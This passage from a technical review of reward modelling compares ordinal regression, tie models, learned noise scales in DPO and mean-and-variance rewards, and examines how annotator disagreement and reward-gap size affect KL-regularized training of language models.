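The ordinal figures are for the version with symmetric boundaries, which scored best in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The ranking of the methods varied a lot. On RewardBench, for example, weights beat ordinal regression on both datasets when training started from Mistral, and soft labels scored best for Zephyr on HelpSteer2.

Compared with a plain Bradley–Terry model, ordinal regression reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282, and the average reward gap in errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors are low-confidence ones on ambiguous pairs. But some of the drop in the gap could be a change of scale. They penalize large boundaries to keep them from growing without limit, and this tends to shrink all the reward gaps, including those on pairs the model ranks correctly.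 It would be fairer to compare the models on the average gap in errors divided by the average gap in correct rankings.

They also tested whether boundaries could be added after training. They took a model trained with margins, left its rewards unchanged, and fitted boundaries to turn its reward gaps into strength ratings. On 448 held-out pairs, this predicted the exact rating 16% of the time, compared with 30% when the rewards and boundaries were trained together. So even if a model has learned from strength ratings, the size of its reward gaps may be a poor guide to how strongly annotators prefer a response.

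Shifting every training label by one level barely affected the RewardBench score, which stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. This is good news for teams whose annotators use the scale differently, but it also means that a good benchmark score is weak evidence of what annotators meant by "slightly better".

Ordinal regression doesn't distinguish the two readings at the middle of the scale either. Afsharrad and colleagues use level 0 both when annotators find the responses about equal and when they are unsure which is better, and training pushes the reward gap toward zero in both cases.

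Training on declared ties raises the same problem. Chen and colleagues built the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In experiments on translation and summarization, adding tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO, but not with the versions that modelled ties. The ties were therefore usable as training data, but these results don't show whether they came from equal responses or unsure judges. Liu and colleagues' result implies that splitting ties or forcing a choice would also have shrunk the fitted gaps.

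### Learning a noise scale

Khorasani and colleagues also work with DPO. The reward of a response in DPO is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was, multiplied by a fixed coefficient. They combine margins with a learned noise scale for each prompt, and they try two formulas:

margin in units of value: (reward gap − margin) / noise scale

margin in units of noise: reward gap / noise scale − margin.

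In the first, "slightly better" means the same difference in value on every prompt. In the second, it means a larger difference on prompts that are harder to judge. The same question arose with tie thresholds.

The experiments don't settle which formula is right. With a small version of Llama, the first formula beat ordinary DPO on 58.8% of 400 test prompts, and the second did so on 58.3%. On another 800 prompts, the second did better, at 56.9% to the first's 55.9%. With a larger Llama, the first did better on both sets, but the two methods used noise scales learned from models of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

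The most successful version used the first formula and adjusted for response length. With a learned scale, the larger Llama beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of the 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when the scale was the same for every prompt. In a direct comparison, the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The judge was another reward model, and each method had only one training run. GPT-4.1 also favoured the learned scale on a separate set of instructions.

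This is fairly good evidence that letting the scale vary improves the responses, but the experiments don't support the conclusion that the network learned which prompts annotators struggle with.

In an earlier version, the researchers trained a network to predict how widely annotators' ratings of a pair varied. On held-out prompts, its predictions correlated only 0.015 with the actual variation. The small Llama trained with these nearly uninformative scales still beat DPO on 56.0% of the 400 prompts and 54.4% of the 800. With the same margins and a constant scale, it beat DPO on 50.5% and 50.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage over a constant scale is uncertain. But a model can clearly beat DPO without a good estimate of annotators' noise.

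The scale may also help by changing how much the model learns from each prompt. When a pair's reward gap equals its margin, the strength of the training signal is 1/(2 × scale), which falls from 1 to ¼ as the scale rises from ½ to 2, the range the researchers allow. Giving certain prompts less weight could improve the final model for reasons unrelated to annotators, for example if the auxiliary models used in the fit handle those prompts badly.

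Response length can also affect the scale. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with identical margins and identical rewards per token (roughly, per word), but one has more variable response lengths. Without the length adjustment, that prompt gets a larger scale.

A simple control would be to shuffle the learned scales among the prompts and train again. If the improvement remained, the match between scales and prompts couldn't be the cause. To test for noise directly, researchers could reverse a known share of the votes on some prompts and check whether the fitted scale rises there.

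### Pairs on which annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why votes split in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were disputed.

Three of the researchers then examined 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

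| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what individuals like, and that it is a mistake to design reward models that treat it as noise. If so, many split votes come from people who firmly disagree, rather than from uncertainty about which option is better or from options close in value.

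However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators. Disagreement about length could reflect taste, but evaluators who can't tell which medical answer is right may also choose by length. Someone reading those two answers later might well record "level of detail" as the cause. The reference sheet on drug interactions would help separate these causes too, since it should reduce disagreement from ignorance and leave disagreement about style mostly unchanged.

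In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) classify disagreement differently, separating prompts that allow several correct answers from pairs whose responses paraphrase each other. The second category is close to our near-equal pair. Neither category covers the medical answers, only one of which is correct.

Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley–Terry models on each pair's majority vote and measured how strongly the models favoured one response. The table gives the average vote share the models predicted for the response they scored higher.

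| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejects the majority's choice | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| Most annotators declare a tie | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| Disputed | 79.8% | 72.2% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 73.1% |

Reward gaps were smaller for pairs that annotators saw as ties, but about as large for disputed pairs as for agreed ones. Majority labels partly explain the second result, since they give a 60–40 pair and a unanimous pair the same label. But even with training on every individual vote, the predicted share on MultiPref was 66.3% for disputed pairs and 66.9% for agreed ones.

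A small reward gap therefore did not help identify disputed pairs. If we drew one disputed and one agreed pair at random and guessed that the one with the smaller gap was disputed, we would be right about 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2 with the majority-vote models, slightly worse than chance.

### Rewards with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model that gives each response a mean reward and a variance. The difference between two rewards follows a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's general law, and judgments of the two responses can be correlated. A difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

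These fixed boundaries make it possible for the model to represent the difference between our example pairs:

| | Tie | Slight preference for either | A significantly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal pair (summaries) | 77% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsure pair (medical answers) | 10% | 19% | 45% | 27% |

The mean-and-variance model raised the chance of correctly picking out the disputed pair to 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. A related model, which predicts the whole distribution of helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model at predicting which response annotators preferred.

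An earlier method that used means and variances, but not ties or strength ratings, scored 54.9% and 57.3% and was much less accurate at predicting preferences. The ratings probably account for some of the difference, though Zhang and colleagues also changed how the model handles correlated judgments.

A chance of about 60% is still low for deciding what to do about a particular pair. The variance also combines taste with ignorance, so a high value could mean that some people love a response and others hate it, or that nobody can tell whether it is correct. As with tie thresholds, the variance will be too small if annotators raise their boundaries for pairs that are hard to judge.

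### What a mistake costs

Suppose we use whichever response one evaluator picks. On either pair this is the worse one 40.1% of the time, so the average loss is

summaries: 0.401 × 0.1 = 0.04

medical answers: 0.401 × 1 = 0.40.

These figures are also the most a perfectly reliable second opinion could be worth. If an expert charged the equivalent of 0.1 units of value, asking would be worthwhile for the medical answers but not for the summaries.

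More votes reduce both losses by the same proportion. With the majority of three independent votes, the average losses are 0.035 and 0.35, and with 101 votes they are about 0.002 and 0.02. Each additional vote therefore reduces the average loss ten times as much on the medical answers. But more votes may not help if evaluators share a false belief.

A team that sends the pairs with the smallest reward gaps to experts can't use this difference, because both pairs have the same gap. It needs some other indication of how much the choice matters, such as a rating of how far apart the responses are, or simply a rule that sends all questions about drug safety to a pharmacist.

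### From reward gaps to a trained model

After training a reward model, developers often use it to train a language model to write responses with higher rewards. To keep the language model from changing too much, they subtract a penalty, which is a coefficient β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Khorasani and colleagues use the resulting relation between rewards and probabilities. If training reaches the optimum, then

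odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(reward gap / β).

With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.405 from a 60–40 split multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^4.05, or about 58. If the model was equally likely to write either response before, it will now write A about 98 times for every 2 times it writes B. The change is the same for the summaries and the medical answers. Developers usually stop training before the optimum, so the actual change is smaller.

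At this coefficient, small differences between reward gaps have large effects. A 60–40 split with nothing but "slightly better" ratings gives these results:

| Loss used for the reward model | Reward gap | The odds are multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, or weight | 0.41 | 58 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.73 | 1,500 |
| Soft label of 70% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.10 | 3 |

The problem is worse for Zhang and colleagues' disputed pairs. When the predicted share is 80%, the factor is (0.8/0.2)^10, or about a million, even if annotators had strong preferences on both sides.

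If the reward gaps matched the true value gaps, the factors would be 2.7 for the summaries and about 22,000 for the medical answers. Adjusting β can't produce these different factors from two equal reward gaps, because it affects both pairs in the same way.

Training more strongly toward one of the medical answers is desirable only if that answer is right. When a reward model learns from one vote per pair, there is a 40% chance that the vote favoured the dangerous answer, though votes on similar pairs may correct the error. For a pair like this, a team should find out which answer is right before considering the size of the reward gap.

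Reward gaps can also be poor estimates of the standardized gap. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if an ordinal model without a penalty gets every training rating right, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Scaling up the rewards also lowers the plain Bradley–Terry loss when each pair has one vote and the network ranks every pair as its annotator did. The size of the gaps then depends on any penalty and on when developers stop training.

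New votes can correct this. A team could collect them on pairs with reward gaps near 0.4 and check whether about 60% favour the response with the higher reward. If only 55% do, the gaps are twice as large as they should be, at least in that range. Once the gaps are corrected, a gap of 0.4 is a reasonable forecast of a 60–40 vote. Sun and colleagues show that an error in the predicted share changes the reward gap more for lopsided pairs. Moving the predicted share from 60% to 61% increases the gap by only 0.04, but moving it from 98% to 99% increases it by 0.7.

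### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues would reply that much of this doesn't matter, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If we replace every reward with its cube, for example, the gaps change, but the best response still has the highest reward. They compare this with ordinary classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even when their probabilities are overconfident.

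The argument works for choosing among responses to the same prompt. If a chatbot writes 16 answers to the lithium question and shows the user the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. The same is true if developers generate several responses and train the language model to imitate the best one. Sun and colleagues say that order is enough for sampling methods of this kind and for contextual bandits, problems in which a system repeatedly picks one action to suit the situation.

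A reward that only ranks the options correctly is not enough for KL-regularized training, where the size of the reward gap determines how far the odds move. It is also not enough for averaging rewards over many prompts, adding a helpfulness reward to a safety reward, or deciding which pairs an expert should review, because each of these requires comparing the sizes of differences.

Even when we only need to know the order of two responses, that order has to be correct. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the difference in value is larger. In one of their models, the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability multiplied by the difference in value. If responses to a prompt vary in quality by a typical amount, 67.5% of labels are correct. Doubling either the annotators' ability or the spread in quality raises this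 to 77.8%, so the percentage of correct labels doesn't show which of the two has changed.

The assumption that larger differences are easier to see fails for our example pairs. The problem is worse if most evaluators trust the reassuring medical answer, because more votes would then make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

Sun and colleagues also suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how quality is distributed, the responses in these pairs differ more in value on average, so annotators should label more of the pairs correctly. Such comparisons would also put the summaries and the medical answers into one set, which would allow some of the tests that depend on shared options. But annotators would have to decide whether a good news summary is better than a dangerous medical answer, and they might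 not all interpret that question the same way.
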